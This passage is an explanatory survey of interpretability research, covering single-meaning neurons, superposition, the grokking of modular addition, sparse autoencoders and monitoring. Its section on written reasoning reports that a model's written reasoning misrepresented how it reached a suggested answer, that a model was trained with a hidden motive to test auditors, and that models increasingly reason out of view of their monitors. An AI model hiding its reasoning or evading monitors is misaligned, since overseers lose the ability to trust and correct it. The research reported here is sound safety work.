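Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at the AI company Goodfire, thinks this kind of mistake happened with the cat and car neuron. Cammarata published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in a newsletter review, Cammarata describes opening the familiar grid of images for 4e:55 and wondering, for the first time, what single thing the neuron might detect. It seemed obvious almost at once that the answer was a V shape, like a cat's pointed face or the front of a car seen at an angle.

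This explanation can be tested, which matters because one found in seconds, after the fact, may well be wrong. If it is right, the neuron should respond to pointed things other than cats and cars. It does respond to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, and to fox faces and V-shaped flames, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Round shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

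The original essay called 4e:55 a V-shape neuron rather than a cat and car neuron. HeadTopics reports that Cammarata revised this on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. The revised claim is easier to defend and explains why cats and cars share the neuron, but it also means that someone who sees the neuron active still doesn't know which of them is in the picture.

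Cammarata counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to a pose or outline shared by different kinds of object. Other neurons have meanings with no common shape, and for these the essay proposes recursive generalization, in which a neuron begins with one meaning and adds related ones step by step. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who looked only at the finished neuron might see unrelated inputs, although each new meaning was close to the one before it.

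Cammarata also blames poor tools, poor explanations based on them, and networks that learned badly. One neuron in a frontier language model fired mostly on "pr", but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali. This looked like an arbitrary mixture, but the decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr".

InceptionV1's last layer was the hardest part of the model to read, which Cammarata attributes to its architecture. He trained versions with later improvements designed to help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% of those in the improved layer were. If the old layer had been unreadable simply because it had too few neurons for its features, this change should not have helped so much. Cammarata himself judged which neurons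 were "easily interpretable", but he has published the model so that others can browse it.

The essay also reinterprets the original example of superposition. In *Zoom In*, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and the researchers supposed that later neurons would recover it. Cammarata, who found this circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now says that nothing in the network reads that combination of neurons, and he knows of no second published circuit like it. His account removes a famous piece of evidence for superposition, but it is weaker as evidence against superposition, because researchers who had moved on to autoencoders had little reason to look for another such circuit.

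### Counting readable neurons

In 2023 Cammarata started a project at OpenAI to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Another language model wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. By their most generous measure, they could interpret about 1.7% of the neurons. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata has since used modern AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 of the model's neurons, and estimates that about 70% have just one main meaning. The sampling error on that estimate is about four percentage points either way, too small to account for the increase.

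For a newer language model, Qwen3-32B, the essay gives preliminary estimates for "neuron poles" instead of neurons:

- About 90% have one main job, often with small related offshoots.
- About 7% have two related jobs.
- About 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Activations in the staircase network never go below 0, but those in most current models can. In Kimi K3's formula, for example, changing u from 2 to −2 while g stays at 1 changes the activation from 1.43 to −1.43. The neuron then subtracts its usual contribution to the next step instead of adding it.

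A neuron's two poles can have different jobs. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, explain why for the common design in which the activation is close to g×u when it is strong. Since g×u equals ¼[(u + g)² − (u − g)²], inputs that make u + g large drive the activation up, and inputs that make u and g differ strongly drive it down. The two corresponding directions are almost perpendicular, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treat every neuron as two features. They would count a neuron with violins at one pole and tax law at the other as having two readable poles rather than one confusing mixture. This is sensible because the activation's sign shows which pole is active. But if 90% of poles have one main job, it doesn't follow that 90% of neurons have one meaning. If the poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and even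 those neurons could have two different jobs.

Mowshowitz points out that going from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like improvement. The two figures concern different models, and one counts neurons while the other counts poles. Even for GPT-2 XL, the 2023 project tested whether a written description predicted a neuron's activations well, whereas the new figure measures how many neurons have one main meaning. A neuron with one main meaning can still do poorly on the 2023 test, because an automatic explainer may fail to put that meaning into words or because the neuron may have many weaker responses that the description does not predict.

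Those weaker responses greatly affect the count. Cammarata gives the example of a Titanic neuron that responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Whether it has one job depends on how weak a response the researcher includes and on whether "the Titanic and related things" counts as one thing. Limits of the tools also made some neurons appear to have extra jobs. The Titanic neuron seemed to fire in unrelated places because it often fired before the word "boat", which a tool that looked only at the preceding text had missed.

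Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this on Google's language model Gemma 3 4B by measuring how well a judge could tell one unit's examples from another's. For the strongest activations, neurons did about as well as features from a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict a layer's output from its input. The neurons did noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole range of activations. So the older and newer views may both be accurate, for different parts of the range.

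### Objections to the essay

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK quotes him calling it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". For example, the "iy" neuron's history may explain why "diy" and "do it yourself" share it, but a strict reader would still count more than one meaning.

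Cammarata already concedes much of this, saying that the percentages depend on thresholds and on what counts as one thing, and that why meanings share a neuron matters more than the score. Cammarata also suggests treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. That is reasonable for studying how networks learn, but anyone using a neuron as an alarm still has to deal with all of its meanings.

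Nanda also objects that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that nothing is missing, and that neurons work in combination. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Kimi K3's 254 million neurons form about 3 × 10^16 pairs, so nobody can check even the pairs one by one. Cammarata expects neurons to become easier to explain as more are understood, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can be doing, as in a crossword. That still would not guarantee that nothing is missing.

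Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to an MIT Technology Review report cited by *Media Monitor* (2026). This is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because a label for a neuron is only a small part of an explanation. In the staircase network, someone who knows that P counts the raised switches and that Q is active when both are up still can't work out what the lamp does without knowing the weight of −2.

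Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said that it does not make the underlying problems easier. The essay presents its claim as a working hypothesis and its audits as preliminary, which partly concedes that it is informal. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November with measurements that others can try to repeat. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which, like K3, divides its neurons into experts.

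The researchers first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to 0, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%, which supports concentrating on strong activations. They then traced how each neuron interacts with the parts before and after it, and grouped the occasions on which it plays the same role into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode whose effects greatly outweighed those of the others. The researchers still describe some neurons as truly polysemantic.

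Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. Given the description, another model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy test, since random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to. It is harder to predict, word by word, how strong the strong activations are. Replacing a neuron's real activations with predicted ones undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching it off. These results are a better answer to Potts than the essay was, but they give little evidence about whether the descriptions together would explain a whole model.

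A group that writes as inneratom-ai questioned how far the first result extends. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In four families of ordinary models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Goodfire tested, inneratom-ai calculated that the companion paper's method keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%, because the paper had left one always-active expert untouched. These findings are compatible with the claim that single neurons are readable, but there are far more of them to read for each token than the percentages suggest.

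### Telling the two hypotheses apart

Superposition and recursive generalization are competing explanations for why meanings share a neuron. Under superposition, the meanings only need to be unlikely to occur together, while under recursive generalization they should be related. This is hard to judge because people can find a connection between almost any two things. Tigges and colleagues mention a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Both words end in "ado", and Colorado has tornadoes, so a reader can explain the link by spelling or by weather without knowing whether either explanation is correct. In a fair test, raters would judge how related pairs of meanings are without knowing which pairs come from the same neuron and which from different neurons. If they didn't rate the same-neuron pairs as more related, that would be evidence against recursive generalization.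 inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90% claim, which could include such a comparison.

Saved copies of a network from different stages of training would provide another test. Recursive generalization predicts that a neuron will respond to "iy" before "diy", and to "diy" before "do it yourself", whereas under superposition a second meaning can appear without an intermediate step. Cammarata says the gradual pattern held everywhere he looked. A stronger test would choose the neurons at random, before anyone knew what they responded to.

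Researchers can also compare the two hypotheses by training the same network at different sizes. Both predict more specific neurons in larger networks, but they differ about small ones. Superposition predicts that unrelated features will share neurons as neurons run out, while Cammarata expects the concepts to become coarser, with one car neuron covering many kinds of car. His retrained versions of InceptionV1, which cover a 300-fold range of sizes, followed the second pattern. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) offers some theoretical support for superposition. It proves that, when the underlying concepts are sparse and activations cannot be negative, the best code gives individual neurons single concepts, but that with too few neurons the best code spreads concepts across many of them. On that account, a network could have readable neurons for its common concepts and shared ones for the rest.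 *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reported clean examples of both single-meaning neurons and superposition in language models.

The way a model uses its neurons offers more direct evidence. In the three-feature example, later parts of the model have to combine both stored numbers to recover the car, as −0.5 times the first plus 0.87 times the second. If features in a real model share neurons like this, a neuron's output should often contain a bit of several unrelated concepts, and other neurons should cancel the unwanted ones. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's internal state and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found a neuron in a Llama model that adds "John" both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel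 writer John. The neuron is polysemantic judged by its inputs, but its effect is easy to state. These results count against widespread superposition in neurons, to the extent that the method used to read the outputs can detect mixtures.

Rare, specific features are the best remaining candidates for superposition. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that respond to each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature fired most strongly on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. In a mixture-of-experts Gemma 4 model, which has many more neurons, the neurons succeeded in 20.1% of cases. These results could mean that the smaller model stores phrases across shared neurons and the transcoder separates them, but some of the transcoder's features may instead be patterns that it builds and the model never uses. When Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained transcoders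 from different random starting values, mainly the features that matched single neurons came back. The others varied from run to run and poorly matched how the original layer reacts to small changes in its input. Removing one phrase's direction from the activations could settle whether the model uses it, by showing whether the model loses its ability to handle that phrase and no other.

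## How much of a network's behaviour has been explained

To explain a behaviour, researchers have to label neurons, work out how the network's parts combine to produce the output, and then check that they are right. They have explained almost everything that one small network does, but in the models people use they can explain only selected behaviours, and their own measurements indicate that a great deal is missing.

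### Testing an explanation

The easiest way to test an explanation is to check whether it predicts the network's output on new inputs. "The lamp shines when exactly one switch is up" passes this test for the staircase network. But it is equally true of the alternative network in which P = A − B and Q = B − A, so it doesn't explain how either network works.

Predicting the effect of an intervention is harder. If the counting explanation is right, holding Q at 0 should give an output of 2 when both switches are up. This happens in the staircase network, but in the alternative network the output stays at 0, which would show anyone who had applied the counting explanation there that it was wrong. An explanation that passes such tests is more likely to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computes and doesn't merely sound plausible.

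Researchers can also measure how much of the network's performance an explanation accounts for. They replace part of the network with a simpler substitute built from the explanation, and measure how much worse it performs. The result depends heavily on the scale they use. Suppose a language model has a loss of 3.0, which rises to 8.0 if they remove a layer and to 3.2 if they replace that layer with the substitute. The substitute recovers 4.8 of the 5 points, or 96%. But the model may have reached a loss of 3.2 after only a tenth of its training, so measured by the amount of training, the substitute recovers 10%. The lower figure is usually more informative, because models gain many of their subtler abilities during the long stretch of training in which the loss barely changes.

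A third measure, the fraction of variance explained, applies to activations. It compares the error of a reconstruction with the error of always guessing the average activation, so a score of 0.7 means the reconstruction's error is 30% as large. The measure treats all variation in the activations as equally important, whether or not the model uses it.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150, so the correct answer is 37. The network had one layer with 512 neurons, and about 227,000 parameters in total. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

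Nobody told the network how to add. The researchers found that it had learned to turn numbers into angles:

- For a frequency k, the network represents each number n by the sine and cosine of the angle n × k × 360/113 degrees. With k = 14, each unit adds about 44.6 degrees. Leaving out full turns, 100 is at 140.2 degrees and 50 is at 70.1.
- The attention step and the neurons combine these values to get the sine and cosine of the two angles added together. They use the school identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Here that is (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940), or about −0.864, which is the cosine of 210.3 degrees.
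- For every possible answer c, the output weights compute the cosine of the difference between this angle and the angle of c. The angle of 37 is also 210.3 degrees, so 37 gets the highest possible score, 1.
- The network does this for five frequencies and adds up the scores.

Going around the circle takes care of the remainder, because 113 units always make a whole number of turns. One frequency would leave the network with near-ties. At k = 14, eight units make 356.8 degrees, so 45 is almost at the same angle as 37. The other frequencies separate them. The real network gives the five frequencies slightly different weights, but with equal weights the scores are:

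| Frequency k | Score for 37 | Score for 38 | Score for 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

Interventions on the network support the explanation well. Simple formulas in a single frequency approximated 433 of the 512 neurons, and when the researchers replaced those neurons' activations with the formulas, the loss rose by 3% and the accuracy did not change. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output seriously harmed performance, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%. When the researchers blocked the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines to the output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of 4.73 from guessing at random among 113 answers.

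An approximation that outperforms the network is still a slightly incomplete account of it, since the parts it leaves out must cause some of the network's error. But the network is no longer opaque for most purposes.

The explanation also showed that the network had been learning gradually before a sudden improvement in its results. The network quickly memorised its training examples but kept failing on other sums until, after about 10,000 passes through the data, it suddenly got nearly all of them right. Researchers call such a delayed jump "grokking". Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from copies of the network saved at different stages. For the first 1,400 passes, this made little difference. Over the next 8,000, the network relied on the frequencies more and more, although its results on new sums hadn't yet improved. The jump came when weight decay, which pulls weights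 towards 0 during training, removed the memorised answers.

This success took a lot of manual work on a task with tidy mathematics. The resulting explanation covers particular trained networks, not how neural networks add in general. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task.

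### Hundreds of parameters and no full explanation

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and challenged other researchers to explain them. The networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list, reading one number at a time and updating their neurons after each.

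Ten parameters are enough for a list of two numbers. ARC gives a handmade version that always works. It has two neurons, U and V. At each step, the new U is the input plus the old V minus the old U, and the new V is the old U minus the old V minus the input, with negative totals replaced by 0. For the list 3, 5, U and V are 3 and 0 after the first number, and 2 and 0 after the second. The first position's score is U − V = 2 and the second's is V − U = −2, so the network correctly picks the first position. The trained network works in much the same way, but a slight imbalance in its weights makes it fail on about one list in 13,000.

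ARC calculated this failure rate from the weights, as its standard for an explanation requires. Under that standard, researchers who understand why a network performs well should be able to estimate its accuracy by reasoning about its structure instead of running it on many examples. Their estimate should be at least as accurate as one from random testing that uses the same amount of computation. For the ten-parameter network, a handful of operations gave an estimate as accurate as one from tens of thousands of test runs.

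ARC sets a stricter standard for full understanding, which counts the surprising facts that an explanation relies on. It counts them in bits, where one bit is a yes-or-no fact that could equally have gone the other way. The explanation of the ten-parameter network needed 14 bits for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparisons between quantities and about 22 for two near-equalities. The total of about 40 should not exceed the bits of selection that training put into the network, and ARC thinks this is plausible here. This rule prevents researchers from presenting an exhaustive list of cases as an explanation. In a deeper network, such a list would need far more bits than the weights contain.

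ARC believes it more or less fully understands a 32-parameter network, which handles lists of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. The next network it studied seriously has 432 parameters and 16 neurons, and handles lists of ten with 95.3% accuracy. Two of its neurons together track the largest number so far. After 3, 7 and 5, for example, one is at about 7 and the other at 0. Three more neurons hold the largest number when one item is left out, relative to the latest input. This is useful because leaving out an item lowers the maximum only if that item is the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number.

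ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy, but it couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to the handmade ones. The other 11 neurons have denser connections, and the small errors in each approximation add up. As of January 2026, ARC could not estimate the network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as it could by random testing, and said doing so would be a major breakthrough.

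The network is a good candidate for a counterexample to Søgaard's conjecture that no small model is inference-opaque. A list of its 432 numbers fits on a page, so it seems fair to call it small. But it is not yet a proven counterexample, because ARC's standard is stricter than Søgaard's, which only requires experts to be able to say why the network gives the outputs it does. They can already say part of that.

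The number of parameters is a poor guide to a network's opacity. Five frequencies summarise most of what the addition network's parameters do, although it has about 500 times as many as ARC's network. Nobody has found a comparable summary of the 432 parameters in ARC's network.

### Tracing answers in a commercial model

Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, is much larger than either of these networks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied it by replacing its neurons with 30 million features from a transcoder. For each prompt, they graphed which features raised or lowered others on the way to the answer, then removed the weak links. Because the replacement does not match the model exactly, the graph also contains "error nodes", which make up the difference but have no interpretation.

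One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". A direct link from Dallas to Austin also contributed. The researchers checked the graph by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, found using a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

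Another prompt asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found such planning in about half of the poems they examined.

These results are impressive for a model of this kind, but they are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged what was satisfying themselves, so the figure doesn't mean that they understood a quarter of the model. They write that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

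The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they don't show why the model attended to one earlier word rather than another. Some of the intervention tests are easier to pass than they seem, because the method holds activations in the earlier layers at values that agree with the graph. The best evidence is therefore a change in the model's final answer, such as to "Sacramento". The researchers warn that a safety check based on the graphs could easily miss something dangerous.

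### What sparse autoencoders leave out

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied three sparse autoencoders, the largest with 34 million features, to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Each explained at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activations.

The effect on a model's performance can be much larger than such a figure suggests. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) cites a test on GPT-4 in which researchers passed one layer's activations through an autoencoder with 16 million features. The model then performed only as well as it had after 10% of its training compute. The autoencoder could have caused this loss by missing many rare features, each relevant to a few texts, rather than one large thing.

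Some of the features that autoencoders find may not reflect what a model has learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. By the usual automated scores, the features were about as interpretable as those from trained models. A random network has learned nothing, but it still turns different words into different activations, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to a particular word and give it an accurate label. An accurate label therefore shows that the feature corresponds to something in the text. To show that the model uses the feature, researchers have to change it and observe the effect, as Lindsey and colleagues did with features for Texas.

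### Making the weights easier to read

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trained language models to be easier to understand. The researchers forced almost all the weights to be exactly 0, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed every part that was unnecessary for a given task. A person can follow every step of one of the resulting circuits, which closes a quotation in computer code. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double ones, and an attention step copies the type of mark to the end of the quotation.

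Sparse models are less capable than ordinary ones that use similar compute, and OpenAI struggled to keep them interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimer, 2026) found that only 12 to 31% of the weights in such a model have a single short description of what they are for, even though the model was built to be interpretable.

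Braun and colleagues, working with the company Goodfire, tried to divide up the weights of a small, ordinary language model after it had been trained. The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. They left out the matrices that translate between tokens and activations, which hold more than half of the parameters, and split the other weight matrices, which hold about 28 million, into simple pieces. Each piece detects one pattern in the activations entering a matrix and responds by adding one fixed pattern to the result. At the end of the process, about 10,000 pieces were in use, and an average of 205 of them mattered for any one token.

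Braun and colleagues use an unusually strict test of which pieces matter. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a lenient test would call both irrelevant. But removing only one changes the output, so both are part of the computation. Braun and colleagues require that the model still works whichever combination of "irrelevant" pieces someone removes. During training, they search for the most damaging combinations and penalise the method for them. They announced the work in an Alignment Forum post, also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, and said there that the results cast some doubt on the faithfulness of circuits found by other methods.

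With all the pieces active, the reconstructed model performed as well as the original had after 82% of its training compute. This mainly shows that the pieces add up to nearly the original weights. Explaining a particular output requires identifying the pieces that matter. When the researchers did this, the figure fell to between 8% and 27%, depending on how they treated the other pieces. At 8%, the loss was 3.02 instead of 2.71, so the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token fell from 6.7% to 4.9%. The pieces also failed their own test if the search for damaging combinations went on long enough, although Braun and colleagues doubt that an explanation should have to withstand an unlimited search.

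These figures are lower than the 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet, but they are based on a stricter measure and cover every layer of the model instead of just one. The researchers also used what they had learned to rewrite the part of the weights involved in predicting emoticons, and the model's behaviour changed as they intended.

### Translating activations into words

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published a method for explaining a model's activations in ordinary English (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). They trained one copy of the model under study to turn an activation into a short text and another copy to rebuild the activation from that text alone, with a higher reward for a more accurate reconstruction. On several Claude models, the rebuilt activations explained 60 to 80% of the variance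 in the originals.

Before the main training, the researchers taught both copies to work with summaries of the text that the model had read so far, and this step alone gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. A good part of an activation therefore evidently records the input rather than hidden reasoning.

To test whether the explanations matched anything the model used, the researchers returned to the couplet, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. The explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", then converted the original and edited explanations back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

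The explanations can also be wrong. One referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, so an invented detail is not penalised if the second copy learns to ignore it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that such inventions are easy to catch when they concern the text, but much harder when they concern the model's reasoning. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. In one case, explanations that kept mentioning Russian helped them trace a model's unexpected replies in foreign languages to faulty training data.

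Anthropic also trained a model to have a hidden motive and had an automated auditor try to find it. Even with the new method, the auditor succeeded only 12 to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% using other interpretability tools.

Anthropic has another method for finding the words that a model is ready to use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction in the model's activations. Moving the activation in that direction makes the model more likely, on average over many texts, to produce the token now or later. The researchers call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space, and compare it to the small part of human mental activity that people can put into words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises the paper for general readers.

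Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, the direction for "soccer" was strongly active. When they replaced this direction with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They then divided each of the model's representations of many concepts into a part inside the J-space, which typically held 6 to 7% of the variance, and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the outside part at the same strength.

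The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance of the model's activations, yet it can largely determine what the model reports. The share of variance explained is therefore a poor measure of how much of a behaviour someone has explained. For example, a natural language autoencoder with a score of 0.8 misses a fifth of the variance, and the entire J-space could fall within that fifth.

The experiment's result is slightly less surprising because the researchers chose the directions for their effect on the model's words. Suppressing the J-space had a less predictable effect, as the model could still write fluently but had much more difficulty with complex reasoning. The method misses many concepts that don't correspond to a single token, and most of the activity outside the J-space remains unexplained.

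### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and on hard enough problems this text is part of the computation. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so a calculation that needs more consecutive steps than those layers can carry out has to pass through written tokens, which the model then reads back in. A person can read the text without the weights or any special tools.

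Reading a model's written reasoning is only a partial substitute for looking inside, because a lot can happen within one forward pass. Claude 3.5 Haiku inferred Texas from Dallas without writing "Texas". In the workspace experiments, a model copied out a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2, and the directions for "nine" and then "seven" became active although neither word appeared in its output. The written reasoning can also misrepresent the process. Lindsey and colleagues describe Claude 3.5 Haiku taking a suggested answer and working backwards to an intermediate value that would lead to it, while its written reasoning looked like an ordinary calculation.

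Still, developers rely on written reasoning to supervise AI agents, often by having another model read it. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines "monitorability" as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

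A study by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, published in November 2026, compared models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. It found that newer models can more often solve hard problems without writing down the intermediate steps, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. The researchers cautioned that a model's ability to control its written reasoning does not prove deception, and in some tests the models with more control were no better at evading monitors. If models write down less of their reasoning, people will depend more on methods that examine activations and weights, none of which yet gives a complete account of a large model.

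### What has been explained so far

The standards in this table differ too much for the percentages to form a ranking. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the sizes of the commercial models.

| What researchers tried to explain | Size of the model | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with remainders (Nanda and colleagues) | About 227,000 parameters | The network still works when only the explained parts remain | Met; the loss fell by 70% |
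| Second-largest of two numbers (ARC) | 10 parameters | Accuracy estimated from the weights | Met |
| Second-largest of three numbers (ARC) | 32 parameters | The same | More or less met |
| Second-largest of ten numbers (ARC) | 432 parameters | The same | Not met as of January 2026 |
| Individual weights of a sparse language model (Marin-Llobet and Heimer) | Small research model | One short description per weight | 12–31% of weights |
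| The weights in the four layers of an ordinary language model (Braun and colleagues) | 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them in the layers | Performance using the pieces that matter for each input | Equal to 8–27% of the training compute |
| One layer of GPT-4 (sparse autoencoder) | Unpublished | Performance with the layer's activations rebuilt from features | Equal to 10% of the training compute |
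| Selected answers of Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey and colleagues) | Unpublished | Insight that the researchers found satisfying | About a quarter of the prompts tried |
| Activations of Claude models, in English (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | Unpublished | Variance explained | 60–80% at one layer |
| Concepts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 can report (workspace study) | Unpublished | Swapping a concept changes the answer | 59% of trials, against 5% outside the J-space |

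## Computational limits on explaining a network

Mathematicians have proved that, for some questions about neural networks, no efficient method gives the right answer for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Such a limit would be the strongest form of opacity in principle. But the proofs cover all possible networks, including very strange ones, and their implications for the networks people train and use are much less clear.

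### Why the barrier is cost

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953, is an even stronger result that may seem to apply here. It concerns questions about what programs do, such as whether a program ever prints the word "yes". No algorithm can answer such a question correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

The theorem requires programs that can use unlimited memory. Such a program may run forever, and no general method can distinguish one that will never finish from one that hasn't finished yet. A forward pass always finishes, because a fixed network has a fixed number of layers. If its inputs have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, since computers store each number in a fixed number of bits. An investigator could therefore, in principle, answer any question about the network's behaviour by running every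 input. The staircase network needs only four runs, but a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^100 possible prompts of 20 tokens, too many for anyone ever to finish running.

Rice's theorem becomes relevant if a language model can write notes to an unlimited external memory and read them back. If the model follows instructions reliably, it can carry out any program that someone puts in the notes, so no algorithm can predict for all possible notes whether the system will ever delete a given file. Real agents have limited disks and time, which makes the question answerable in theory, though usually not in practice.

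### Easy to check, hard to find

Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, such as its square. The class P consists of the yes-or-no questions that efficient methods can answer. The class NP consists of those where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check efficiently. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives the example of a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Anyone can add up the distances on a proposed route to confirm that it is under a given length, but finding such a route can take a very long time.

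A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would provide an efficient method for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Nobody has found an efficient method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP, which would mean none exists.

Katz and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that a basic question about networks of ReLU neurons, which turn negative totals into 0, is NP-complete. Given simple limits on a network's inputs and outputs, the question is whether any allowed input produces an output within the specified range. An engineer might use it to check that no allowed input produces a dangerous output.

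The proof works by turning logic puzzles into networks. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to make each letter true or false so that all the conditions hold. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one neuron that computes C − A − B can check this condition. Its activation is 1 if the condition is broken, which happens only when C is true and A and B are false, and 0 otherwise. With one such neuron per condition, the sum of their activations is the number of broken conditions, so asking whether the sum can be 0 is the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. A full proof also has to exclude inputs such as 0.5, which Katz and colleagues do with extra neurons. Since 3-SAT is NP-complete, a method that quickly answered all such questions about networks would quickly solve every problem in NP.

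### Reasons that guarantee an output

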